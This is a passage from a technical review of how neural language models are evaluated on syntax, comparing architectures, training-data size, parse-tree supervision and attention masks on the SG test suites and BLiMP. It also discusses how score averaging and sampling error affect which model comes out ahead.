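Some suites are much harder than others, so Hu and colleagues expressed each score as a difference from the average of all the models on that suite. For example, a model that scores 55% on a suite where the average is 40% gets +15 points. They then averaged these differences for each architecture and for each amount of training text. The averages varied much more between architectures than between amounts of text.

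To test this, they fitted a regression that predicted a model's score on a suite from its design and from the logarithm of the number of training words. Both factors helped significantly. They then removed each one in turn and compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of values the regression estimates, and L is the probability of the observed scores under the fitted regression. A lower AIC is better. The AIC was −581 without data size and −574 without architecture, so removing architecture hurt the regression more. By the usual conversion, a gap of 7 corresponds to a relative likelihood of e^3.5, or about 33, in favour of the regression without data size.

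The gap shows that architecture predicted the scores better than data size in this experiment, but not that it matters more in general, because the result depends on how widely the experimenters varied each factor. Using a training set 100 times larger, or comparing designs more alike than an RNNG and a five-word model, could reverse the order. The architectures also differed in more than network design, since the RNNG learned from parse trees and the others did not. To check whether one unusual model produced the result, Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the five-word model, without GPT-2 and without both, and got the same pattern each time.

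### Results by syntactic circuit

The differences between designs varied a good deal across syntactic circuits. Hu and colleagues tested this with interaction terms, which allow the effect of a factor to change with the circuit. The statistical model fit better without the terms for data size (AIC −654) than without those for architecture (AIC −623). This gap of 31 is much wider than the gap of 7 for the overall effects, so a ranking of designs on one circuit may well not hold for another.

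Data size made little difference within most circuits. The exception was Agreement, where models trained on only 1 million tokens did poorly. This may be because a model has to learn whether each noun and verb form is singular or plural, and it can't do so for words that hardly appear in its training data.

Model design also made little difference on Licensing, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this circuit may involve a different kind of processing from the others. But differences from the average would also be close to zero if the suites were too hard for all the models, because they would all score about equally badly. Results from the off-the-shelf models favour this second explanation. JRNN did poorly on Licensing even with 800 million tokens of training data, but the published GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL did better than every other model on every circuit, including Licensing. More text and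 a larger transformer therefore did help, but only at scales well beyond those in the controlled experiment.

Five of the suites also have a harder version, with extra words before the measured region, such as "who lived long ago" in the sentence about the artist and the painting. These suites cover center embedding, the pseudo-cleft and three of the garden-path constructions. The extra words don't change what is grammatical, so a model that represents the structure should score the same on both versions. How much scores changed depended on the architecture, and Hu and colleagues note that the RNNG was more stable than the ON-LSTM. GPT-2-XL scored close to the maximum on the original five suites and no lower on the harder versions.

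### GPT-2's borrowed vocabulary

Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 models took their vocabulary of word pieces from the published GPT-2, which had been trained on a far larger corpus. All the other models used whole words from their own training sets. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on whole words from the two larger newspaper sets, its perplexity was still good, but its SG score fell sharply. They call this work preliminary and give no figures.

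It isn't obvious why a list of word pieces should matter so much. The list carries some information about which strings are common in a much larger body of text. Pieces also let a model treat a rare word as a combination of familiar parts, whereas a whole-word model has only a class for it. If "architects" is an unknown word, for example, a whole-word model can tell that it is plural only from its class label.

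Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 models trained on 14 and 42 million tokens scored roughly the same as the published GPT-2, with less than 1% of its training data, and they took this as a sign of diminishing returns to data. But some of that score may come from the vocabulary, which they borrowed from the published GPT-2. *Transformer Grammars*, a later paper, trained a different transformer on the same 42-million-token set with a different vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, and that model scored about nine points below the published GPT-2. Hu and colleagues' conclusion about architecture is safer, because it held when they left GPT-2 out of the analysis.

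The word-level GPT-2 is also perhaps the clearest example of perplexity and syntactic performance diverging, since the architecture and training text stayed the same and only the vocabulary changed.

### Larger LSTMs and more text

A year earlier, *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) compared 125 LSTMs that differed only in layer size and training data. There were five layer sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units, and five amounts of Wikipedia text, from 2 to 80 million words, with five samples of text for each combination. All the models had the same vocabulary of 28,438 words, which avoids the difficulty with perplexity described above. The test sentences were Marvin and Linzen's, with the original verbs replaced by common ones ("is", "was", "has" and their plurals) so that even the smallest models would have been trained on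 both forms.

They compared groups of models using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. A value above 10 is strong evidence of a difference, and a value below 1 favours no difference.

| Change in training text | Bayes factor | Change in layer size | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 million words | 5,508.8 | 100 to 200 units | 768.5 |
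| 10 to 20 million | 0.1 | 200 to 400 | 63.5 |
| 20 to 40 million | 12.9 | 400 to 800 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 80 million | 0.2 | 800 to 1,600 | 0.1 |

Extra units stopped helping at 400. Extra text helped a great deal at first and unevenly after that.

Accuracy varied widely between constructions, which the overall figures don't show. When the verb was right next to its subject, every model trained on at least 10 million words was nearly perfect. Accuracy on agreement across a prepositional phrase kept improving with more training text. For verbs inside a clause without "that", as in "the movies the security guard has", accuracy levelled off at around 70%. For reflexive pronouns across a relative clause, it stayed between 61% and 76% regardless of model or corpus size.

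The oddest result came from sentences with two verbs. The LSTMs struggled with "the authors laugh and have books", which has no distractor, but did better on the longer "the authors know many different languages and have books" once they were large enough and had enough text. Increasing the training data from 10 to 80 million words helped only with the longer kind. This is the opposite of the usual worry that neural networks can't extend a short pattern to longer sentences, and a suite with only long sentences would have missed it.

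Van Schijndel and colleagues then estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They measured the percentage by which errors fell between 20 and 40 million words and assumed that every further doubling would cut errors by the same percentage. For example, if errors had fallen from 20% to 18%, a cut of one tenth, reaching 5% would take about 13.2 doublings of the 20 million words, or roughly 180 billion words. They estimated that an LSTM would need more than 10 billion words for each construction on which it did not already match people, and trillions of words to reach 99.99% accuracy on most constructions, which they called impractical.

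These estimates depend heavily on the doubling they start from. For the longer sentences with two verbs, the appendix gives estimates of 4 × 10^78, 10^10 and 2 × 10^16 words from three successive doublings. The calculation can show that progress was slow, but not where it would end.

They also compared their LSTMs with two early transformers, GPT, trained on one billion words, and BERT, trained on 3.3 billion. The transformers did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten agreement conditions. The comparison was loose because the transformer results came from another researcher, who had scored the sentences differently and kept the rarer verbs.

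### Stack networks and ten restarts

If syntax needs something like a stack, one can build a stack into the network. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks* (DuSell and Chiang, 2021) connects an LSTM to a separate stack memory. At each word, the LSTM computes how strongly to add an item to the stack or remove one. These strengths vary continuously, so ordinary training can adjust them. An earlier design, the superposition stack, blends the results of adding, removing and doing nothing. DuSell and Chiang's stacks are nondeterministic, which means they track many possible sequences of operations in parallel.

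On five artificial languages made of nested patterns, the best version of the model came within about 0.07 bits per symbol of the best possible prediction. It was then trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of about a million words of English newspaper text, and scored on perplexity and the SG suites.

The superposition stack had the lowest test perplexity of the 33 configurations in the paper's appendix, 115.4, but the second-lowest SG score, 38.7%. The configuration with the highest perplexity, 127.6, had the third-highest SG score, 46.3%. Across all 33, the correlation between perplexity and SG score is about +0.47, so the models that predicted text worse tended to score slightly better on syntax. The perplexities lie in a narrow range, so I would not draw much of a conclusion from the sign of this correlation, but there is no sign that lower perplexity brought better syntax.

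## Language models trained on explicit sentence structure

The stack networks had a memory suited to nested phrases, but they had to learn from plain text where each phrase begins and ends. Syntactic language models such as the RNNG learn from parse trees, which mark these boundaries. Since 2021, researchers have built these models mostly from transformers.

Researchers usually report an SG score for a new design. Hu and colleagues had scored an RNNG on the suites and supplied parse trees for their newspaper text, so anyone could train a new model on the same sentences. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (Qian, Naseem and colleagues, 2021) used that text to make its results comparable with the RNNG's. The suites also take little computation to run. Scoring one sentence means considering many parse trees, and the released suites have only 842 items, compared with BLiMP's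 67,000 pairs. Qian and colleagues had the computing resources to score only a tenth of BLiMP. Perplexity is less useful because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on it for most syntactic language models.

### From a parse tree to a word's surprisal

The usual method writes the tree into the text as brackets. With S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase, the sentence about the farmer becomes:

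`(S (NP (NP The farmer NP) (PP near (NP the clerks NP) PP) NP) (VP knows (NP many people NP) VP) S)`

The eight words have become 22 tokens. The brackets are extra entries in the vocabulary, and the model predicts them in the same way as words. If x is the words, y is the tree and z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens, the probability of the sentence and its tree together is:

P(x, y) = P(z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₁, z₂) × …

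Labeling tens of millions of words by hand is impractical, so the trees come from an automatic parser and include its mistakes. The brackets can make the words easier to predict. For example, a verb is likely after `(VP`, and the closing `NP)` before `(VP` marks the end of the whole subject, including "clerks".

Some designs also mask attention, setting some of its weights to zero. Attention is the only way information passes from earlier tokens to later ones in a transformer. *Transformer Grammars* (Sartran et al., 2022) uses masks to make the model build a sentence phrase by phrase. At a closing bracket, the model can attend only to the parts of the phrase that has just ended, and it combines them into a single vector (a list of numbers). Later tokens can attend to this vector but not to the words inside the phrase. When the model predicts "knows", it can attend to `(S`, to the vector for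 "The farmer near the clerks" and to `(VP`, so "clerks" can affect the verb only through the vector. Each closing bracket appears twice in the input, once to combine the parts and once to predict the next token.

The test suites need the surprisal of words alone, so the brackets have to be removed from the calculation. The probability of a string of words is the sum over all its possible trees:

P(x) = Σ P(x, y)

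The surprisal of a word w after the text C is log₂ P(C) − log₂ P(C followed by w), where each probability is a sum over partial trees.

The garden-path sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" shows how this works. Suppose that, after "chaos", the trees in which "kicked" is the main verb have 15/16 of the total probability and those in which somebody kicked the child have 1/16, and that "found" is practically impossible in the first group but has a probability of 1/4 in the second. The overall probability of "found" is then 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64, a surprisal of 6 bits. Adding "who was" before "kicked" rules out the first group and lowers the surprisal to 2 bits, so the misleading analysis accounts for the other 4 bits.

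A sentence has too many possible trees to sum over all of them. To score a whole sentence, researchers usually take 300 candidate trees from a parser. To score a word partway through, they usually run a beam search, which extends the most probable partial trees, often 300 of them, and discards the rest. The search compares partial trees only when they have all reached the next word. Brackets are much easier to predict than words, so a tree that was still adding brackets would otherwise seem more probable than one that had already produced the word.

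The sum over candidate trees cannot exceed the true probability, so the calculated perplexity is an upper bound on the true perplexity. A word's surprisal is the difference between the logs of two such sums, so it may be too high or too low. If the search had discarded every tree in which somebody kicked the child, "found" would have a far higher surprisal than the model's full distribution implies. On the SG suites, Sartran and colleagues used candidate trees from a separate parser, so the parser's accuracy affects their scores. Qian and colleagues used trees generated by the language model itself.

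### Results on the 2020 newspaper text

Qian and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch several times on the 42-million-token newspaper set. With words alone, it averaged 66.5% on the SG suites. Adding brackets that mark the parse trees raised the average to 72.3%. A version that also reserved two attention heads in each layer, one for the phrase in progress and one for everything outside it, reached 74.8%. On the BLiMP sample, the three averages were 70.8%, 75.1% and 75.3%. The models' perplexities were very similar. By circuit, the models trained with trees did better on Agreement, on "any" and "ever", and on Garden-Path Effects, but slightly worse on Gross Syntactic Expectation.

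The published GPT-2 scored 80.8%, so the brackets closed about 40% of the gap to a model with far more training text. The gap is surprisingly large, because Hu and colleagues' GPT-2, trained on the same newspaper text, had done about as well as the published one. Qian and colleagues' words-only version had the same design and borrowed vocabulary but scored 14 points lower, so the vocabulary alone cannot explain the high score of Hu and colleagues' model in 2020.

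Sartran and colleagues' comparison is the most reliable because they trained each of three 252-million-parameter models from 100 random starting points. The words-only model averaged 69.5%, a model with brackets and ordinary attention averaged 80.2%, and the masked model averaged 82.5%. The masked model also outscored Gopher (79.5%) and Chinchilla (79.7%), two language models hundreds of times its size.

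The words-only model did worse than the other two on every circuit except Gross Syntactic Expectation, where it scored nearly 100%. Sartran and colleagues point out that only a few words, such as "after", introduce subordinate clauses, so a model can learn this pattern without trees. The mask made a clear difference only on Licensing. "No managers" and "any" may be many words apart, but they are close in the tree, and the mask favours such connections.

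To check whether the trees had to be correct, they also trained models on incorrect ones, such as trees that always branch to the left. The masked model's score fell to between 52% and 57%, and the unmasked model's to between 53% and 64%, all below the words-only model's score. Misplaced brackets therefore lowered scores, even though they added as many tokens as correct ones.

The mask also made predictions worse on whole documents, where the masked model's perplexity was 26.3, compared with 22.1 for the unmasked tree model and 23.1 for the model trained on words alone. The masked model was worse at predicting rare words and at repeating words from earlier sentences, probably because it could no longer attend directly to those earlier words.

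*Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) replaces phrases with dependencies, which link each word to the word it belongs to. In "The farmer knows", "The" depends on "farmer" and "farmer" on "knows". The model produces the words along with tokens that create these links. After each link, a mask merges the two words into a single vector and hides the originals. In "The manager to the side of the architects likes to gamble", the model merges "to the side of the architects" into "manager" before it reaches the verb. The model with the mask correctly preferred "likes" here, while the one without it preferred "like".

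The masked model scored 83.9%, the unmasked one 81.1% and the words-only baseline 76.6%. Masking helped on four circuits and made little difference on the other two. However, the evidence for the mask is weaker than it appears from these averages. The masked model passed 685 of the 842 items and the unmasked one 673. There were 69 items that only the masked model passed and 57 that only the unmasked one did. If the two were equally good and the items independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

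The unmasked model scored higher on BLiMP, with 77.3% against 76.1%. Zhao, Lou and Tu attribute this to tests that depend on meaning. For example, "No actor arrived at at most six lakes" is unacceptable because of the word "No", which the mask hides once the model has merged it into "actor". This can't be the whole explanation, because the mask in Transformer Grammars hides "no" in much the same way, and that mask helped most on Licensing.

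The most thorough comparison of designs is by Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*. They trained 16 models that all combine the parts of each phrase into a vector, varying four choices:

- whether every phrase has exactly two parts or can have more;
- whether the model writes both opening and closing brackets or only closing ones;
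- whether the transformer itself or a small separate network combines the parts;
- whether a mask hides the parts afterwards.

The 16 scores ranged from 40.8% to 82.4%. A words-only model scored 64.1%, and a model with brackets but no combining step scored 73.1%. The four lowest scores, all below 52%, came from the designs whose small network had to combine phrases with any number of parts. The four best designs beat both baselines in all six circuits.

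A high SG score did not mean better performance on other measures. The design that scored 82.4% had a worse perplexity than the words-only model (24.15 against 17.31) and wrote worse summaries of news articles. Tree models were also slower, taking 26 to 84 milliseconds to generate a token, compared with 5.6 for the words-only model.

All four studies used the same 42-million-token newspaper set:

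| Study | Words only | Trees, ordinary attention | Trees, best version with restricted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 66.5% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| Sartran and colleagues | 69.5% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Zhao, Lou and Tu | 76.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Zhao, Xve and colleagues | 64.1% | 73.1% | 82.4% |

Trees helped in every study, and in the first three the brackets alone produced most of the gain. In the last study, brackets with ordinary attention reached 78.6% when every phrase had exactly two parts, so much of the apparent gain from the combining step is due to the form of the tree.

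Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the words-only baselines in the first column differ by up to 12.5 points, about as much as the largest effects of adding brackets. Even Zhao, Lou and Tu, who copied most of Sartran and colleagues' settings, got a baseline seven points higher, though their faster training of the word representations may have contributed.

### Structure without extra tokens

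The model in *GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicts words as usual, with no brackets in the text, while a side module builds a dependency graph by linking each new word to earlier ones. A word in this graph can depend on several others, unlike in a tree. For each earlier word, the model calculates its number of links, its depth, and its distance from the current word in the graph. It adds this information to the attention calculation, so the structure influences attention without blocking any of it.

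With graphs based on meaning, such as who did what to whom, the best version scored 79.7% on the SG suites, 7.6 points above its words-only baseline. A larger words-only model with about as many parameters as GiLT scored 71.8%, slightly below the baseline, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. On a tenth of BLiMP, the best version gained only 0.6 points, or about 40 of 6,700 pairs. Another version, which used ordinary syntactic trees, gained 1.0 point on BLiMP but only 0.2 on the SG suites.

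Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the published GPT-2 on the newspaper text. Its SG score rose from 79.4% to 84.6% without graphs and to 85.5% with them, so most of the improvement came from the additional text.

Their paper gives lower scores for earlier models than those models' own papers do, such as 79.6% for Transformer Grammars instead of 82.5%. Huang and colleagues left out a group of tests labelled "other", which contains a single sentence. The two figures agree if the earlier average counted this sentence as a seventh group with a score of 100%:

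(6 × 79.6 + 100) / 7 = 82.5

The same calculation raises their 81.2% for the dependency model to the 83.9% reported in that model's own paper. One sentence seems to have added about three points to each score.

All of these models need a parser to supply the structure they train on. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) studies three designs that build their own trees while learning to predict text, and tests them on BLiMP rather than the SG suites. No design was best on every measure. Retraining the same design on the same text produced noticeably different trees, so a good score from such a model doesn't mean that its trees match the structure linguists would assign.

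### Pause tokens and larger models

The brackets that mark phrases also add tokens. A transformer carries out a full round of computation at every token, so a model with brackets does more computation per word, whatever the brackets mean. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, controlled for this by inserting "pause" tokens, which have no content, after every word or piece of a word. One pause after each doubles the length of the text, and two triple it. Brackets make it about 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times if each closing bracket appears twice. If brackets helped only by adding computation, pauses should help about as much.

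Their main experiment has 12 configurations, one with plain text and 11 with brackets. The 11 differ in how they write the tree:

- with one, two or three copies of each closing bracket;
- without opening brackets;
- with neighbouring closing brackets merged into one;
- with the brackets shuffled among the words.

The models also differ in attention. Some use ordinary attention, while others use the Transformer Grammars mask or a looser one that leaves the words inside finished phrases visible. Two split their attention heads evenly between two kinds of attention.

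Among models with 100 million parameters trained on BBC news articles, the plain-text model scored 69.80 on the SG suites and the tree model with single closing brackets scored 81.40. A control with one pause per word piece and no syntax scored 75.11, which is nearly half of that gain. The tree model with doubled closing brackets scored 79.47, and its control with two pauses scored 76.97, about three-quarters of the gain. The pauses helped much less on BLiMP, where the plain-text model scored 70.77, the pause models 70.85 and 72.59, and the two tree models about 81. Compared with plain text, shuffled brackets raised the SG score to 76.56 but lowered the BLiMP score to 67.77. An improvement of several points on the SG suites is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model used the trees.

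The version without opening brackets had the best SG score at this size, 85.38. Restricting attention did not help on the SG suites, where the full mask scored 79.19 and the looser mask 78.62. Ordinary attention also runs faster because it works with standard software for speeding up transformers.

At 500 million parameters, the tree model with single closing brackets scored 83.43 and the plain-text model 80.88. Doubling the closing brackets brought no gain over plain text (80.68), but both tree models improved on Agreement and were more than ten points ahead of plain text on BLiMP. The models of this size were trained on a cleaned set of about 0.8 billion tokens. In an earlier run on a longer text full of repeated articles, the tree model scored 63.13 and the plain-text model 71.11. Wang and colleagues warn that their runs differ in training text, amount of training and settings, so comparing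 them does not isolate the effect of model size.

The largest models had 1 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. At this size Wang and colleagues trained only five models, once each. The SG score here is the average of the six circuit scores:

| | Plain text | Tree, single closing brackets | Tree, doubled closing brackets | One pause | Two pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
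| Agreement | 87.72 | 85.96 | 80.70 | 75.44 | 82.46 |
| Licensing | 74.81 | 78.20 | 78.95 | 73.31 | 72.18 |
| Garden-Path Effects | 93.42 | 98.03 | 94.08 | 94.08 | 95.39 |
| Gross Syntactic Expectation | 98.91 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.91 | 100.00 |
| Center Embedding | 94.74 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.74 |
| Long-Distance Dependencies | 78.44 | 77.52 | 80.28 | 77.52 | 74.77 |
| **SG score** | 88.01 | 89.95 | 89.00 | 86.54 | 86.59 |
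| BLiMP | 79.65 | 81.79 | 80.98 | 80.83 | 80.36 |
| Average of 11 other tasks | 53.20 | 53.56 | 55.88 | 55.17 | 55.80 |

The better tree model scored 1.94 points higher than the plain-text model on the SG suites, or about 17 more items correct out of roughly 840. With one training run per model, a gap this size could be due to chance. In Sartran and colleagues' experiment, scores for the same model varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, although larger models may vary less. Trees no longer helped with Agreement, where plain text did best. But both tree models beat both pause models on the SG suites and on BLiMP, though the smallest gap on BLiMP was only 0.15 points.

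On the 11 other tasks, multiple-choice tests of reading, common sense and school knowledge, the extra computation seems to have mattered more than the trees. The tree model with doubled closing brackets averaged 2.68 points more than the plain-text model, and the model with two pauses averaged 2.60 more. These two models differed significantly on only two tasks: the tree model was better at yes/no questions about a passage, and the pause model at choosing how a text continues. Without the yes/no questions, the pause model would be slightly ahead, with 55.04 against 54.71. The tree model also had the advantage that a parser had marked the structure of every question and answer. Wang and colleagues did not train any models with structural masks on this text at this size, so their results do not show whether masks would help a model this large.

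### Architecture or data?

Hu and colleagues found in 2020 that architecture mattered more than data, but they counted the RNNG's parse trees as part of its architecture. Later transformer experiments add brackets to the text of an otherwise standard network, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the network's design from that of the information in the trees. In Sartran and colleagues' comparison, the brackets account for 10.7 of the 13.0 points gained, and the masks for the rest. Because brackets are a kind of training data, part of the advantage attributed to architecture in 2020 may have come from annotated text.

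The amount of data also matters much more over a wider range. Wang and colleagues' largest training set was about 2,400 times the size of the largest one in 2020. In the four studies above, plain-text transformers trained on the smaller set scored between 64% and 77%. A plain-text transformer with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored 88%, higher than any of the tree models trained on the newspaper text. Because this model was also larger, the comparison does not show how much the extra text alone contributed. Together, the larger model and training set raised the score far more than the trees did, which added at most 2 points at that scale.

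Trees also had less room to improve on the largest plain-text model, which scored above 93% on three of the six circuits. Its weakest circuit was Licensing, where it passed 199 of 266 items (74.81%). Licensing is the most informative circuit because both tree models did better than the plain-text model, passing 208 and 210 items, and both pause models did worse, passing 195 and 192. Brackets thus seem to have helped with "any", "ever" and reflexive pronouns in a way that extra computation did not, even after 100 billion tokens of text.

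## What a single average score hides

Nearly all papers on syntactic language models report an SG score, but they calculate it in at least four ways, and the choice can change which of two models scores higher. The average can also hide large differences between models on individual circuits.

### Several averages with the same name

Hu and colleagues average the pass rates of the individual suites, and Sartran and colleagues do the same with 31 suites. Huang and colleagues instead calculate one pass rate for each of the six syntactic circuits and average those, as do Wang and colleagues. Some other papers seem to have counted the single sentence labelled "other" as a seventh circuit, which added about three points to their averages.

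The size of each circuit can be worked out from Wang and colleagues' results, because each rate is a whole number of passes divided by the number of items in the circuit. Their Agreement rates include 64.91% and 84.21%, which are 37 and 48 out of 57. The rates of their ten models with 500 million parameters all fit the item counts in the next table. The counts add up to 841, one fewer than the 842 released items, because they leave out the "other" sentence.

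The last three columns show how much each circuit contributes to the final score under three rules. Pooling means dividing the total number of passes by the total number of items.

| Syntactic circuit | Suites | Items | Average over suites | Average over circuits | All items pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 | 57 | 9% | 17% | 7% |
| Licensing | 10 | 266 | 30% | 17% | 32% |
| Garden-Path Effects | 6 | 152 | 18% | 17% | 18% |
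| Gross Syntactic Expectation | 4 | 92 | 12% | 17% | 11% |
| Center Embedding | 2 | 56 | 6% | 17% | 7% |
| Long-Distance Dependencies | 8 | 218 | 24% | 17% | 26% |

When the average is taken over circuits, failing one more center-embedding item lowers a model's score by 0.30 points, compared with 0.06 for a Licensing item. The chance level is about 31% with this average and about 28% with an average over suites.

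None of these weights measures how important a construction is in English. The number of items in a suite depends on how the original experimenters built their sentences, and the number of suites in a circuit depends on what earlier papers happened to test. Averaging over circuits keeps the ten Licensing suites from dominating the score, but makes it depend heavily on the two smallest circuits.

DuSell and Chiang average over suites. Weighting their six circuit rates by the number of suites in the table reproduces their overall scores. For one LSTM, this gives the 43.3% they report, while a plain average of the six rates would be 45.6%. But they probably used a different rule for passing an item. Each Agreement item has two inequalities, and they seem to have scored these separately, for a total of 114 rather than 57. All 33 of their Agreement rates are multiples of 1/114 to within rounding,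 and many, such as 65.8% (75/114), cannot be a number of passes out of 57. Gross Syntactic Expectation items also have two inequalities, and the rates there are likewise multiples of 1/184, where 184 is twice 92.

If so, their LSTM's 66.7% on Agreement is not comparable with the 66.7% that one of Wang and colleagues' models scored. The LSTM met 76 of 114 inequalities, so it could have met both inequalities on anywhere from 19 to 38 of the 57 items (33% to 67%). Scoring the inequalities separately also raises the chance level on Agreement from 25% to 50%.

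Papers report different scores even for the same model. Sartran and colleagues give 78.4% for the published GPT-2, which they calculated from Hu and colleagues' results, while Qian and colleagues give 80.8%. This 2.4-point difference is about as large as the 2.3-point gain Sartran and colleagues got by adding a mask to a model trained on trees.

### Two models with nearly equal scores

Wang and colleagues' plain-text model with 500 million parameters averaged 80.88. Their model with trees and the full Transformer Grammars mask averaged 79.55, and the control with one pause after each word piece averaged 79.00. These averages are within two points of each other, but that doesn't establish that the three models have learned about the same amount of syntax. The next table shows how many items each model passed.

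| Syntactic circuit | Items | Plain text | Trees with full mask | One pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 57 | 37 (64.91%) | 48 (84.21%) | 38 (66.67%) |
| Licensing | 266 | 210 (78.95%) | 210 (78.95%) | 196 (73.68%) |
| Garden-Path Effects | 152 | 119 (78.29%) | 120 (78.95%) | 123 (80.92%) |
| Gross Syntactic Expectation | 92 | 87 (94.57%) | 68 (73.91%) | 89 (96.74%) |
| Center Embedding | 56 | 51 (91.07%) | 51 (91.07%) | 46 (82.14%) |
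| Long-Distance Dependencies | 218 | 169 (77.52%) | 153 (70.18%) | 161 (73.85%) |
| **Average over circuits** | | 80.88% | 79.55% | 79.00% |
| **All items pooled** | 841 | 673 (80.02%) | 650 (77.29%) | 653 (77.65%) |

The masked model scores 19 points higher than the plain-text model on Agreement and 21 points lower on Gross Syntactic Expectation. These differences nearly cancel in the average. If Long-Distance Dependencies were excluded, the two models' averages would be within 0.14 points of each other.

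Whether the masked model or the pause model scores higher depends on how the scores are averaged. The masked model is ahead by 0.55 points on the average over circuits, but it passed three fewer items in total. An average over suites would probably also favour the pause model, by about 77.7% to 77.4%, though these estimates assume that the suites within a circuit are all the same size. The masked model's lead comes from Agreement and Center Embedding, which together have only 113 items but make up a third of the average over circuits.

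The breakdown by circuit also shows a pattern across the ten models that the averages hide. Four of the models use a structural mask in at least some of their attention heads. On Gross Syntactic Expectation, they scored between 66% and 79%, while the six models with ordinary attention scored between 86% and 97%. On Agreement, three of the four masked models scored higher than every model with ordinary attention. Yet the masked models' SG scores, from 79.55 to 81.58, are in the middle of the others' range. It isn't clear why the masks were so harmful on Gross Syntactic Expectation, because in Sartran and colleagues' experiment the masked and unmasked tree models scored about the same on that circuit.

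If one model does at least as well as another on every circuit, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Only two of the 45 pairs among the ten models meet this condition. In these pairs, the two tree models with the highest SG scores each do at least as well as the two-pause control on every circuit. In the other 43 pairs, each model beats the other on at least one circuit, so either could come out ahead depending on the weights. This is partly because the standard counts every win, and many are by only one or two items, which could easily be luck.

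### Sampling error

The test items are a sample of the sentences that researchers could have written, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. For an average over circuits, the standard error is:

SE = (1/6) × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + p₆(1 − p₆)/n₆)

Here p₁ is the pass rate on the first circuit and n₁ is its number of items. The result is 1.5 points for both the plain-text model and the masked model. Agreement and Center Embedding account for nearly two-thirds of the plain-text model's sampling variance, because they have few items and the rule gives them a lot of weight. The standard error of the pooled score is slightly smaller, at 1.4 points.

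If two scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. Two equally good models would then differ by more than 4.3 points only about 5% of the time. Of the 45 pairs among Wang and colleagues' ten models, only four differ by that much.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because all the models are tested on the same items. An item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The two dependency models described earlier disagreed on 126 items, and counting only those gives the difference a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 if the two sets of results had been independent. If testing on the same items reduces the standard error by the same proportion here, a gap has to be about 3 points to stand out,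 so one or two points is still too small.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect. Many items share verbs and sentence patterns, so the 841 items carry less information than 841 unrelated sentences would.

The plain-text model and the masked model have statistically indistinguishable average SG scores, but they differ more clearly on individual circuits. The plain-text model leads on Gross Syntactic Expectation by about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even after allowing for the comparison of six circuits. The masked model leads on Agreement by about 2.4 standard errors, which would be weak evidence by itself, but two other masked models also did well there.

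The standard test for two models on the same items is McNemar's test. It ignores every item that both models pass or both fail. If b is the number of items that only the first model passes and c the number that only the second passes, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The plain-text model passed 23 more items than the masked one. That difference is significant at the 5% level (a McNemar statistic above 3.84) if the models disagree on fewer than 138 items. From the circuit totals, we know only that they disagree on at least 47. The two dependency models disagreed on 126, and a plain-text model and a masked tree model may well be less alike than those two were. We therefore can't tell whether the 23-item gap is significant without the results for individual items.

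Wang and colleagues estimated uncertainty for their models with 1 billion parameters, but only on the 11 other tasks. They used a paired bootstrap, which draws a new test set at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and scores both models on it, 10,000 times. The spread of the score differences between the two models shows how much those differences depend on which examples are in the test. The same procedure would work for the SG suites.

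Retraining a model from a new random starting point also changes its score, but averaging over many training runs does not make up for having few test items. Sartran and colleagues trained each design 100 times, which gives a very precise estimate of its average score on these particular sentences, but that average could still shift on a new set of sentences.

### SG scores against BLiMP scores

If the SG score measured how much syntax a model had learned in general, other syntactic tests should rank models in much the same way. Wang and colleagues also scored their ten models with 500 million parameters on BLiMP:

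| Model | SG score | Items passed (of 841) | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees without opening brackets | 83.67 | 704 | 81.10 |
| Trees, single closing brackets | 83.43 | 690 | 82.76 |
| Trees, looser mask | 81.58 | 686 | 83.21 |
| Plain text | 80.88 | 673 | 72.31 |
| Trees, doubled closing brackets | 80.68 | 668 | 83.72 |
| Trees, looser and full masks mixed | 80.11 | 667 | 83.22 |
| Trees, ordinary attention and full mask mixed | 79.76 | 667 | 83.37 |
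| Trees, full mask | 79.55 | 650 | 83.32 |
| One pause | 79.00 | 653 | 70.85 |
| Two pauses | 78.18 | 645 | 72.69 |

The plain-text model scores 1.33 points higher than the fully masked model on the SG suites but 11.01 points lower on BLiMP. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The SG and BLiMP rankings of these ten models have a correlation of 0.05. For the 15 models with 100 million parameters, the correlation is 0.53, largely because the models trained on correctly placed brackets did better than most of the others on both benchmarks.

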